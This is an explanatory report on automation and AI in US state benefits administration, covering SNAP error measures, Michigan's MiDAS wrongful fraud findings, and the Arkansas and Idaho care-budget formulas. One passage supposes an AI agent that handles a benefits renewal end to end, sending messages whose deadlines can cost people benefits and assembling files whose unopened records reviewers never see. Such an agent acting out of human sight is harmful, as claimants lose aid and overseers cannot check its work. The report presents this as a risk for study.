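# State and City Governments as Testbeds for AI Agents in Public Administration

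## What do state and local governments decide, and what changes when AI does part of it?

State and local governments in the United States run most of the programmes that help people pay for food and health care or get by when they are out of work. Their agencies take applications, check documents and make determinations, the official decisions on a person's eligibility, benefit amount, overpayment or fraud. Software has done parts of this work since the 1970s, and for more than a decade some agencies have let it make determinations without a person deciding the case, a practice known as auto-adjudication. The newest systems use large language models, which are trained on text and can read documents and write answers. Some of these systems are AI agents, which carry out a task in several steps, using tools such as databases, forms and messages, without a person directing each step.

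Benefits offices are good places to study AI systems because they have counted their own mistakes for many years. An outsider can therefore compare an AI system's record with the office's earlier record.

### Who runs benefits

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly called food stamps, shows the usual division of powers. Congress and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) set the rules, and states apply them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Errors and Fraud in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* (2018), state agencies handle most dealings with recipients, while USDA oversees the states and handles most dealings with shops. The federal government pays the full cost of benefits until October 2027, when a 2025 law starts charging part of it to many states with high error rates. The federal government and the states used to split the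 cost of running the programme equally. Since October 2026 the states have had to pay 75% of it, according to OPB's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026).

Unemployment insurance, the weekly payments to people who lost work through no fault of their own, leaves more to state law. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025), a law review article on automation in benefits offices, describes how the federal government supplies broad guidelines and most of the administrative money, while state agencies decide the claims. States also run Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, with a mix of federal and state money. In some states, including California and New York, counties employ the caseworkers. In other countries, cities often do this work. Dutch and Swedish municipalities, for example, run their countries' last-resort welfare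 payments.

Federal control over these decisions is looser than the number of rules suggests. A state that misses its unemployment insurance targets files a corrective action plan. States filed 874 of these plans in 2022, and some were only a few sentences long. The next step is to withdraw all administrative funding, which the federal government appears never to have done. In SNAP, USDA can fine states, and it assessed seven of them a total of $102 million for fiscal 2023. Federal rules also reserve determinations for public employees hired on merit, but Ho and colleagues found states experimenting widely with AI, partly because nobody has settled how those rules apply to a machine.

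### One application, from form to appeal

When a warehouse worker with two children applies for SNAP online or at a local office, the state has 30 days to get benefits to her. In 2023, twenty states met that deadline in fewer than 80% of cases.

Next, her documents must show where she lives and what she earns. She is paid every two weeks, and her last two payslips show $700 and $900, the second with overtime. The usual method multiplies the average, $800, by 2.15 to get a monthly income of $1,720. A hurried caseworker who mistakenly uses only the newer slip gets $1,935. The rules disregard a fifth of earnings and cut the benefit by 30 cents for each remaining dollar of income, so the mistake lowers her benefit by about $52 a month, leaving aside any deduction for rent.

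Federal regulations also require an interview. Ho and colleagues note that people commonly call the interview the largest barrier to the programme, since offices often hold interviews only in working hours. The caseworker goes through the documents with her, and the agency makes its decision. It must then send her a notice explaining what it decided, why, and how to contest the decision. If she is approved, money arrives each month on a card that food shops accept.

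In most states, she has to prove her income again after six or twelve months or lose the benefit. The state may also select her case for a quality review in any month. If the agency finds that it paid her too much, she will usually have to pay the money back, even when the agency made the mistake, as Bergh and Rosenbaum (2026) point out in *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families*, written for the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that opposes the 2025 law. At each of these points she can ask for a hearing before an official who took no part in the decision.

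An unemployment claim follows a similar process, except that the former employer can dispute the worker's account of why the job ended. An adjudicator, the unemployment system's caseworker, then has to find out who is right, which can take weeks. Either side can appeal the decision to an administrative law judge.

### Four kinds of system in the same case

"AI" in government can mean almost any of the software used on this worker's file. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts it into five types: hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic. The paper separates two types when the difference between them matters to a public value, such as whether a citizen can contest a decision or an auditor can inspect its logic. In its sample of highly cited research, 31% of papers were motivated by one type of system but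 studied another, and 41% drew conclusions broader than the system they studied could support. Glass-box and black-box systems both learn from past data and commonly produce a score, so they can be treated as one type when following a single case, which leaves four types.

Fixed rules are the oldest kind of automation. A programmer codes the averaging and the multiplication by 2.15, and the software applies them identically to every file. Anyone with access can trace the result, at least in principle. Rystrøm and colleagues caution that thousands of intersecting rules can become too complex for people to understand, and that a neutral-looking rule can still do harm. Their example is a rule that refuses anyone who has been out of work for more than six months, which may exclude women on maternity leave. If the programmer has misread the regulation, every applicant in the same position gets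 the same wrong answer.

A risk score is a number from a statistical model that estimates how likely a case is to contain an error or fraud. The jump from $700 to $900 might resemble past cases in which someone misreported wages, and the model would rank this file high for a second look. The score is not an estimate of her income. If the file turns out to be in order, she is a false positive, and the harm to her depends on whether the agency pays her or holds the money while it checks.

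A language-model assistant reads the scanned payslips and drafts, for example, a summary for the caseworker with a remark that the overtime looks like a one-off. The caseworker can use the draft, change it or ignore it. The assistant's errors are harder to foresee than those of a system with fixed rules because no programmer wrote out the steps it follows.

An agent might handle her renewal from start to finish. It opens the file, queries a wage database, finds a mismatch, sends her a message asking for another payslip, reads the reply, changes the income field and passes the case on for payment or closure. Several of these steps affect her before there is any determination. The message starts a deadline, and if she misses it, she can lose the benefit without anyone having judged her ineligible.

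| System | Who decides | Who acts | What a person sees before the action takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The people who wrote the rules, once, for all cases | Software, or a caseworker who confirms the result | The result on a screen; under auto-adjudication, nothing |
| Risk score | A caseworker or investigator, though whoever sets the cut-off decides whom to check | The caseworker or investigator | A score or flag, sometimes with reasons |
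| Language-model assistant | The caseworker | The caseworker | A draft, with the original documents at hand |
| AI agent | Software for the steps along the way; for the determination, whoever the agency has designated | Software | A request for approval, a log, or nothing, according to the agency's settings |

The second column describes the official arrangement, but in practice a caseworker with a long queue may approve whatever the screen shows. This is called automation bias, where people accept a machine's output even though their own judgement or the evidence would have shown it was wrong. It matters most where the human check is the only safeguard. An agent makes that check harder because a reviewer who approves the last step sees a file the agent has assembled, and may never learn which records it did not open.

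### How often agencies get it wrong already

Any claim that AI improves on this needs a baseline, and SNAP has two. One is the payment error rate, which adds overpaid and underpaid benefits and divides the total by all benefits issued. In fiscal 2025 it was 10.62%, or $10.1 billion, with overpayments accounting for 9.28 points and underpayments for 1.33 (USDA, 2026). State rates ranged from 2.47% in South Dakota to 23.15% in Alaska.

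*10 Things to Know About the SNAP PER* (2026), from APHSA, the association that represents state human services agencies, says the figure is not a measure of fraud and that most findings concern unintentional differences. Politicians sometimes treat it as a measure of fraud. The figure comes from a sample of about 1,000 cases a year in each state. State reviewers check the cases, and federal reviewers recheck some of them. The figure leaves out small errors. The threshold in fiscal 2023 was $54, so the warehouse worker's missing $52 a month would not have counted.

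The fullest breakdown of SNAP payment errors is in the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Quality Control Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2025). The payment error rate that year was 11.68%, and 16% of households on the programme received a wrong amount. Agencies caused 57% of the errors and recipients 42%, but agencies caused 82% of underpayments. Income was the largest source of errors. Every state already ran its programme on ordinary software, and Bergh and Rosenbaum list computer programmers alongside caseworkers and recipients as people whose honest mistakes count towards the error rate. The baseline for judging AI is therefore the combined performance of staff and older software.

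The payment error rate leaves out people whom the agency wrongly turned away. The Food Research & Action Center, an anti-hunger group, points out that a state that refused every applicant would have a payment error rate of zero (FRAC, 2026). USDA tracks refusals separately in the case and procedural error rate, which is the source of the often-quoted claim that agencies get 44% of denials wrong. That rate was 44.1% in fiscal 2022, 44.5% in 2023 and 43.8% in 2024.

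SNAP's case and procedural error rate covers more than wrong decisions. According to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*, reviewers sample cases in which a state denied, suspended or ended benefits, and they record an error if the decision, the wording or timing of the notice, or the procedure was wrong. A correct refusal with an unclear letter counts as an error. In fiscal 2023 the decision itself was inaccurate in 17% of cases, and reviewers classed another 2% as insufficient. FRAC overstates what the rate measures when it describes states with rates above 50% as having wrongfully refused or cut off more than half of their eligible applicants and participants. The rate is a share of refusals and closures, many of them correct, and most of the errors lie outside the decision.

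In another respect, the rate understates the problem. FRAC notes that when an applicant cannot reach a caseworker for the interview, the refusal is counted as proper. NBER's *SNAP Eligibility Enforcement and Program Adoption* reports that in Los Angeles in 2018 and 2019, 33.7% of applications were refused over a missed interview and only 6.5% because the household did not qualify. Some of the applicants who missed interviews would have failed on income anyway, so nobody knows how many eligible people end up without benefits. The 17% is the better figure for wrong decisions, but it is a minimum for wrong outcomes.

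Each quarter, the Department of Labor has 60 to 100 unemployment insurance determinations from every state scored out of 100 for fact-finding, use of the law and written reasoning. A determination passes if it scores at least 95, and a state's performance is acceptable if at least 75% of its determinations pass. Ho and colleagues calculate that states met this standard 52% of the time between 2010 and 2019.

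### Two senses of "testbed"

A state can serve as a testbed through a planned trial, in which the agency or its research partners decide in advance who gets the new procedure, who keeps the old one and what they will measure. *Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials* (Giannella, Homonoff and colleagues, 2023) reports such a trial with 65,000 SNAP applicants in Los Angeles, some of whom could start their interview at a time they chose. Approvals rose by six percentage points and early approvals doubled. The trial did not involve AI, but the same design would work just as well for testing an AI interviewer.

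More often, "testbed" describes a live rollout. An agency switches a system on for everyone because it needs the system, and other states, courts and researchers work out afterwards what happened. MiDAS, Michigan's unemployment insurance system, was a testbed only in this sense. It wrongly accused tens of thousands of claimants of fraud.

Some rollouts create a comparison group by accident. In *SNAP Work Requirements, Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials*, Cook, Cox and East (2026) made use of the work requirements' exemption for people aged 50 and over and of periods when the rules did not apply. In the state they studied, the agency refused 65% of cases with the requirements in force and 60% without them. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance* reports that the whole increase came from people who did not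 complete the process. A state that introduces an AI system county by county and keeps its records could produce similar evidence.

The idea of states as laboratories goes back to a 1932 dissent by Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis, and SNAP fits it unusually well. Fifty states use largely the same benefit formula, the same interview requirement and the same two error measures, and federal reviewers recheck the results. Staff, software and procedures differ, so when one state changes its software, results in the other states show what would probably have happened without the change.

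The comparison needs care because error rates can change sharply from year to year. New Jersey's payment error rate was 6.2% in fiscal 2022, 35.7% in 2023, 14.3% in 2024 and 6.9% in 2025. An AI system bought in 2023 would have appeared successful by 2025 even if it had no effect. States also rank differently on payment errors than on errors in refusals and closures. In fiscal 2023 Texas had a payment error rate of 6.7%, compared with Pennsylvania's 16.6%, yet reviewers found fault with half of Texas's refusals and closures and 29% of Pennsylvania's. A state that judged a new system by payment errors alone could count it a success while it turned eligible people away.

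## What went wrong in Michigan's MiDAS system?

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency opened the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to claimants in October 2013. For its first 22 months, the system issued fraud determinations without a person deciding the cases, then billed people and seized their money. The agency later withdrew about 44,000 fraud findings from that period, roughly 70% of those it re-examined.

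MiDAS followed fixed, branching sets of if-then rules, which the agency called logic trees. The judge in one of the main lawsuits, *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, described the system as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". Much of the detail about how it worked comes from that case, in which five claimants sued contractors and officials, and especially from the 2020 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

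### Why the state wanted it, and who built it

The 2008 recession pushed Michigan's unemployment rate to a peak of 15.3%, and by 2010 the state's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to Carr's University of Michigan case summary, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. State auditors had also found that the agency may have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years. The agency's main computer was 30 years old. Officials wanted its replacement, MiDAS, to improve customer service and the accuracy of the agency's data, according to OPEN MINDS in *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017). They also wanted it to auto-adjudicate as many parts of the claims process as possible, according to the federal appeals court for the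 Sixth Circuit in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*.

The state hired three main contractors. CSG Government Solutions, a Chicago consultancy, ran the project office from 2010 and advised on fraud policy. FAST Enterprises signed a contract in August 2011 to adapt its commercial software for Michigan. SAS Institute, a software company, signed in December 2012 to supply a fraud detection product whose results would feed into MiDAS, according to *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (2018), an earlier opinion by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The agency wrote the logic trees, and FAST coded them.

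CSG recommended some changes that would make fraud findings more likely and others that would give claimants more protection. It told the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the consequences seemed too harsh. It suggested removing some questionnaire answers that cleared a claimant, such as the answer that an overpayment was a mistake. If an employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures, it recommended spreading the person's earnings evenly over the period. But CSG also wanted claimants to be told plainly in the questionnaire that it concerned fraud, that their employer's information pointed to an overpayment, and how much they might owe. It also proposed that the software only recommend a decision, which an examiner would review.

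The agency adopted the income spreading and a questionnaire that gave claimants fewer ways to avoid a fraud finding, but it left out the clearer wording and let the software decide. Even CSG's version of human review favored the software, since an examiner would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with it but not to agree.

### From a flag to a seized tax refund

A case usually began when MiDAS found a mismatch between an employer's records and what a claimant had told the agency, such as wages for a week for which the claimant had drawn benefits. Sometimes a former employer disputed the claim and a staff member opened the file.

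MiDAS then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. Claimants who had chosen electronic correspondence found it in their online account, MiWAM, and had 10 days to answer, while those who used paper had 14. The form did not state the facts behind the suspicion or warn that not answering would count against them.

Failing to respond, or giving certain answers, led to a finding that the claimant had knowingly misled the agency. The 2018 opinion, which drew its facts from the claimants' complaint, gives the example of a yes-or-no question asking whether the person had intentionally provided false information. In its later opinion, the district court found that some answers triggered a determination of intentional fraud even when the claimant had stated on the form that she did not intend to give false information. Michigan's penalty was for deliberate deceit, but MiDAS had no programming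 to determine intent.

The determination usually came at night, followed by three documents. Two had the same title and form number, but one explained why the agency thought it had overpaid and the other said that the claimant had misled it. The third listed the money owed. The claimant had 30 days to contest the finding, and the notices did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause. MiDAS then sent a demand for repayment, penalty and interest. If the claimant did not pay, it requested her tax refunds from the state and federal tax authorities. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took part of her wages.

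According to the complaint, MiDAS searched claims from the previous six years. Many of the people it flagged had therefore long since stopped claiming benefits and had no reason to open the online account where the agency posted its questionnaire. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first-named plaintiff, last drew benefits in June 2013. The agency posted her questionnaire in May 2014, and a year later MiDAS recorded fraud because she had not replied. The agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay $28,380 in penalties. In testimony she admitted that she had left the agency's letters unread and sometimes deleted its emails, because she was no longer seeking benefits.

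Hyon Pak returned paper questionnaires in September 2012, before MiDAS existed. In December 2014 a staff member typed his old replies into the new system, and about four hours later MiDAS closed his cases as fraud. He said he learned of this in 2016, when the government intercepted his tax refund. The agency eventually reversed the findings.

One plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, acknowledged that she had misreported her wages but said it was a mistake. She had moved, and letters to her old address came back undelivered while the agency collected $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages. She later signed a bankruptcy judgment admitting fraud. The Sixth Circuit, which ultimately ruled for two agency supervisors, noted that the questionnaires invited claimants to add a statement and that months or years passed before any of the four remaining plaintiffs lost money. The delay did little to help claimants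 who did not know about the fraud finding.

### How averaging turned honest weeks into fraud

Employers reported wages to the state quarterly, while claimants reported theirs weekly. To compare the two, MiDAS divided a claimant's quarterly wages by the number of weeks in the quarter and treated the result as their pay for each week.

Suppose an employer pays a worker $1,200 a week for the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lays her off. She claims $250 a week in benefits for the remaining eight weeks and truthfully reports that she earned nothing in them. The quarterly record shows only her $6,000 total. The software divides that by 13 and enters $461.54 for every week, so she appears to have hidden a job in each of the eight weeks after the layoff.

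Suppose pay of $461.54 would have disqualified her from the whole $250. The agency would then record an overpayment of $2,000 (8 × $250). The law at the time set the penalty at twice the overpayment for amounts below $500 and four times the overpayment for amounts of $500 or more. Her penalty would be $8,000, and her total bill would be $10,000 before interest, although she owed nothing.

Only the timing of her wages is wrong, but the error affects the people the programme serves. Anyone who loses a job partway through a quarter has wages in some weeks and none in others, so averaging assigns earnings to weeks when they were unemployed unless someone obtains the weekly figures.

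Khadija Cole's case shows the pattern. MiDAS recorded that she had earned exactly $733.45 every week from 5 April to 28 June 2014 and that the agency had overpaid her $362 each week, for a total of $4,706, with a penalty of $18,824. Identical wages for 13 weeks are a strong sign of averaging, and the district court pointed to evidence that the agency had flagged her because of what it called an "arbitrary" policy. Cole, like Mendyk, later admitted fraud in a bankruptcy settlement, so her case does not prove that she owed nothing. The US Department of Labor eventually stopped Michigan from using averaged wages to show that a person had worked in a particular week.

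### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

MiDAS also accused people of fraud because it could not read their records. The Detroit Free Press obtained internal files and appeal decisions for a 2017 report, which Government Technology republished as *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. The files and decisions suggest that data was transferred incorrectly from the old mainframe. In April 2014 a judge threw out a finding against Robert Kester, a landscaping worker who had correctly told the agency he quit his job. The judge blamed a "glitch" in MiDAS, and the agency's representative conceded that Kester had committed no fraud. In July another judge wrote that a fraud notice had gone out because MiDAS could not read the fact-finding information on file.

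MiDAS also could not read answers that claimants faxed or mailed, because the agency scanned them into a separate filing system. Nathan Gazza of Marquette faxed his form, but MiDAS never processed it. A judge reversed the fraud finding against him in January 2015.

In May 2014, CSG told the agency that the source documents for converted cases were often no longer available, and in September it reported that these cases made up a third of the workload. In the same reports, CSG mostly praised MiDAS for its efficiency. An agency that measured speed and cost could have taken the reports as good news, because a system that treats an empty file as fraud gets through cases very quickly.

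According to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), the number of appeals waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. The state's Auditor General published a critical report that June. On 7 August 2015, more than 15 months after the Kester decision, the agency stopped MiDAS from issuing fraud determinations on its own. It kept using the rest of the system, with staff making the final decision on fraud.

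The Auditor General published two more reports in 2016. The February report found that judges had affirmed only 8% of the fraud findings they reviewed, compared with 21% of the agency's other decisions. They reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the other 92% of fraud findings. The April report, which FOX 17 covered in *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016), called on the agency to tell people more clearly why it was accusing them. Michigan also stood to lose $100 million in federal funding if it did not re-examine its cases, according to WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases* (2016).

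### How many findings were wrong

The published error rates range from 44% to 93% because they cover different sets of cases. The best-known figure, 93%, comes from the agency's first review, finished in 2016. Associated Press (2017) reported that reviewers looked at 22,427 findings that MiDAS had made alone and overturned 20,965. They upheld the other 1,462, or 6.5%, which is close to the judges' 8%. The review covered ordinary machine-made cases, whereas the judges' figure alone could have exaggerated the problem because people who appeal may have better cases than people who do not.

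The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then reviewed the remaining 62,784 fraud findings, which people had not appealed. It reported on the review in August 2017 in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*.

| Review | Findings reviewed | Findings reversed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, made by MiDAS alone | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Early 2017, some staff involvement (partial count) | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |
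| Full review, made by MiDAS alone | 40,195 | about 34,000 | 85% |
| Full review, passed to an investigator | 22,589 | about 10,000 | 44% |
| Full review, all findings | 62,784 | 43,928 | 70% |

The rows overlap, so adding them together would count some findings twice. The total of 43,928 comes from SBAM, the state's small business association. If the 22,427 findings from 2016 are all among the 40,195, the agency reversed about three quarters of the remaining machine-made findings, which explains why the reversal rate fell from 93% to 85%.

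The agency's categories also shifted. In May 2017 it cited about 28,000 findings with some staff involvement, but by August it counted only 22,589 that had gone to an investigator, and the number it classed as automated had nearly doubled. Cases like Cole's, in which an employee opened the file and MiDAS then made a fraud finding within seconds, may partly explain the change.

The number of people affected is less certain than the number of findings, because one person could have several. Carr writes that the system wrongly accused about 40,000 people, but that number matches the agency's early count of everyone whose case was under review, including people whose findings it later upheld. By August 2017 the agency put that count at 49,910. If the reversals were spread evenly among them, about 35,000 people had at least one wrongful finding.

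When the agency reversed a finding, it withdrew the accusation of fraud and the penalty, but it did not necessarily accept that it had paid the right amount. In its August 2017 release, it said that most people whose findings it reversed had received money they were not entitled to, without intending fraud. The agency had an interest in describing its mistakes this way, and an earlier release gives reason to doubt the claim. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that 72% of the reversals in staff-involved cases came from findings based on averaged wages. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often failed to do. In many such cases, nobody had established whether there was an overpayment.

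The 93% is the share of reviewed findings for which the agency could not support an accusation of deceit, not the share of people who had received the correct amount. Even people who had been overpaid were harmed by the accusation, because someone who had received $2,000 too much by mistake faced a bill for $10,000 instead of $2,000.

### What the 44% shows about human review

The agency withdrew 44% of the findings that an investigator had handled, so human involvement did not make an accusation reliable. The records suggest this was because staff, even when they made a determination themselves, used the same averaged wages and logic trees as the software. The logic trees required a finding of fraud when a claimant did not answer. Automation bias may have played a part, but an investigator who followed the agency's policy exactly, without trusting the software too much, would still have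 reached the wrong result.

Michelle Davison's case shows that an employee's name on a file did not guarantee careful handling. Agency employees' names appear beside all but one of the steps in the relevant period. The questionnaire went to an address where she said she no longer lived, and the agency's first notice of determination came back undelivered. She phoned in December 2014 and gave her new address, but nobody sent the questionnaire again. The agency issued another fraud determination in January 2015. She won her appeal in May 2017.

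The difference between 44% and 85% does not show that investigators halved the error rate. Cases were not assigned to investigators at random, and the ones they received may have been more suspicious from the start. The 2017 review also covered only fraud findings, so it left out every case that an investigator had looked at and cleared.

Suppose investigators receive 1,000 flagged cases, 900 of them false positives. They clear 820 of the false positives but confirm the other 80 along with the 100 real frauds, so 44% of their 180 findings are wrong. Now suppose a second group receives 180 flagged cases, 80 of them false positives, and confirms every one. Its error rate is also 44%, even though it caught none of the false positives and the first group caught about nine in ten. Telling the two groups apart would require the agency to publish how many flagged cases its investigators closed without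 a finding.

### The penalty fund

Michigan had the highest fraud penalties in the country. According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), the state's contingent fund, which collected penalties and interest from people accused of fraud, grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. In December 2016 the legislature took $10 million from the fund to help balance the budget.

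The fund's growth does not prove that officials wanted false findings, because penalties for real fraud also went into it. The agency eventually refunded $20.8 million. Unless that was far less than it had wrongly taken, false accusations from these 22 months account for only a modest part of the $155 million. In many reversed cases, the agency had not collected any of the penalty. Sander Levin, the Michigan congressman who had pressed for the reviews, thought the first refunds were small compared with the fund and asked for a full audit of it.

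The agency still had an incentive to find fraud. A wrongful finding had little immediate consequence for the agency, because the claimant had to do the work of overturning it, and it could bring in five times the disputed benefit. Auditors, however, had already criticised the agency for wrongful payments. A manager who saw fraud findings jump after the launch therefore had reasons to take the increase as proof that the software worked.

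### Refunds, a settlement and a new law

By early 2017 the agency had repaid about $5.4 million to 2,571 people. The full review raised the total to $20.8 million. The state also dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). The refunds did not compensate people for other harms they suffered in the meantime. Carr describes foreclosures, repossessed cars, bankruptcies and failed credit checks.

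Compensation for that harm came much later and reached fewer people. Grant Bauserman and other claimants sued the state in 2015. In October 2022 the two sides agreed to settle for $20 million, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action*. The state supreme court had limited the class to people from whom the agency first collected money on or after 9 March 2015, so people who lost wages or tax refunds earlier in the MiDAS period got nothing from the settlement. A judge gave final approval in January 2024. Bridge Michigan reported about 3,200 class members, which makes the average $6,250 each before lawyers' fees. The claimants' lawyer said each would receive more than they had lost.

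The rules changed sooner, when the legislature passed a bill in December 2016 that made the agency's switch to staff decisions permanent. Michigan law now forbids fraud determinations that rest solely on discrepancies a computer has identified. The agency also settled a separate suit over its practices, as it reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). It promised to have trained staff review all potential fraud cases, to send fraud determinations by post as well as email, to obtain wage records that could be tied to a particular week, and to hold off collecting while an appeal was pending.

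The promise to tie wages to specific weeks probably did more to prevent a repeat than the legal requirement for a human decision, which drew the most attention. That requirement would not have stopped an investigator from confirming a finding based on averaged wages, as happened in thousands of cases. Tying wages to weeks removes the false evidence before anyone looks at the file.

### MiDAS after 2015, and its replacement

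MiDAS remained in service for another 11 years, and during the Covid-19 pandemic its errors favored claimants instead. Auditors found that the agency had paid more than $245 million on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022, according to Michigan Public's *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023). Michigan Capitol Confidential, which a free-market think tank publishes, reported in *Unemployment agency undercalculated penalties for fraud* that the agency had also set fraud penalties too low at least 49.4% of the time because it had programmed MiDAS incorrectly, and may have missed $840 million in penalties. The agency blamed its aging system and its dependence on the vendor for its slow response to necessary changes (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2023).

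In November 2022 the agency chose the consultancy Deloitte to replace MiDAS with a new system, at a cost of more than $78 million over ten years (*Unemployment agency chooses Deloitte to replace UIA's aging computer system*, 2022). The new system, MiUI, was due to be fully running in 2025, but the launch slipped to 2026. Employers began using it to file their taxes on 23 February, and claimants began using it on 9 November.

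The move again required the agency to transfer old claims data, the step that had gone wrong in 2013. According to *Michigan unemployment service to be down for a week beginning Monday afternoon* (Briscoe, 2026), the agency closed its website, phone lines and offices for a week while staff moved the records. MiWAM, the online account where many questionnaires went unread, is now permanently offline.

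Within days the new system had a smaller version of the old problem. MiUI requires claimants to certify every week, instead of every two, that they are still out of work. Because of the changeover and the shutdown, some people may receive notices that they certified late, along with a questionnaire to answer promptly. Daily Press' *UIA launches new unemployment system, MiUI* (2026) reports that the agency will review each case and expects to find in most of them that the person was not late or had good cause.

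State officials say automating routine steps will free staff for complicated claims, as Briscoe (2026) reports in *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*. The agency also promises in *General MiUI Questions* that MiUI will connect to other databases to identify fraudulent claims accurately. The benefits side of the system is less than a month old, so there is no error rate yet to check that promise against.

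## Did other state and city systems fail in the same way?

Deloitte, which Michigan hired to replace MiDAS, also built the software Tennessee uses to decide who gets Medicaid. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Tennessee's Medicaid agency had broken the law, partly because of faults in that software. Courts have also ruled against Arkansas, Idaho and Indiana over benefits systems. Rotterdam stopped using a score that ranked welfare recipients for investigation.

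The failures in Indiana, Arkansas and Idaho had different causes and effects. The tools in Arkansas and Idaho set how much care an eligible person could have, not who was eligible. Indiana's trouble began when it replaced local caseworkers with call centres, and very little of it came from an algorithm. Writers often treat these cases as one kind of failure. In Truthout's *AI Algorithms Intended to Catch Welfare Fraud Often Punish the Poor Instead*, for example, a law professor lists all three among the states where algorithmic errors affected Medicaid eligibility.

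### Arkansas: care hours by formula

Arkansas pays through Medicaid for attendants who help disabled people at home. Nurses decided how many hours each person needed until January 2016, when the state merged two programmes into one, ARChoices, and began using a formula called Resource Utilization Groups to set the hours. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says the federal government approved the merger on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool.

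The software grouped people by diagnosis and answers to questions about their needs. The group determined the hours of home care, and most people could get fewer than 40 a week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). Nurses could not add hours for someone they thought needed more.

Seven recipients sued in January 2017. They said their hours had fallen by an average of 43%, according to Justia's summary of the state supreme court's ruling, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. That average is a poor guide to the cuts for the roughly 8,000 other recipients, because these seven had good reason to sue. They alleged harms that included going without food, lying in soiled clothing and missing treatment, according to the case database Midpage.

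The department could probably have counted the losses in advance by running the new formula on old answers, since it had used the same assessment questionnaire to decide eligibility since 2013. Kevin De Liban, the recipients' lawyer, told Axios for its 2026 article *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* that the state had made no such projection. He also said that nobody on its staff could explain how the algorithm worked until more than a year and a half after it came into use. De Liban eventually worked it out himself. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that the software also mishandled cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few.

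In November 2017 the state supreme court upheld a temporary order protecting the seven. In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen banned the algorithm because the department had not given adequate public notice before adopting it, as Associated Press (2018) reported. He ruled on procedure and did not decide whether the hours met people's needs. The department then issued an emergency rule that would have let it keep using the algorithm. Griffen suspended the rule and held the department in contempt, according to a later report by Associated Press (2018). The supreme court overturned the contempt finding in 2019, though Chief Justice Dan Kemp wrote in dissent that the department seemed to have sidestepped the ban, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

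The department had a reasonable defence for not going back to the old method. In a 2018 email quoted by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, a federal Medicaid official told it that "the State may not use nurse discretion to allocate attendant care hours". Nurses' judgements can also differ. But the federal government had asked for an objective tool, and the state chose to introduce this one without first finding out whose care it would cut. Kemp noted that the department had not shown that it ever asked whether another method would be acceptable.

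### Idaho: a budget built on 733 records

Idaho gives each adult with a developmental disability who lives outside an institution a yearly budget for care. An assessor visits, fills in a form about needs such as feeding, toileting and nursing, and enters the answers into a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet starts from a fixed sum, the constant, and adds or subtracts an amount for each answer:

budget = constant + adjustment for each answer

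One woman's calculation for 2011–12 began with a constant of $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 because of her living arrangements, for a subtotal of $30,167.94 before the remaining adjustments.

The state had changed the weights, variables and constant in July 2011, according to Midpage (2015), and many budgets fell. The letters gave the new amount without explaining the drop. Courthouse News reported that participants sued, alleging cuts of up to 42%. The case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, forced the state to disclose how it had built the tool.

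The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how the state lost most of its data. The state began with the records of 3,512 participants and threw out about 1,300 that were plainly wrong. Another 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in the state's systems. More were incomplete or unbelievable, including one that listed a $24 million budget for one person. The state loaded 998 records into its statistical software, which could use only 733 of them, or 21% of the original set. The court put the loss at 66%, which fits only if the 1,300 records discarded at the start are excluded.

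The state's own analyst found that the surviving records substantially underrepresented the region around Caldwell, apparently because of a change in record-keeping there. The state argued that 733 records were still enough for a statistically sound result, but a larger sample with the same gap would also have been unrepresentative.

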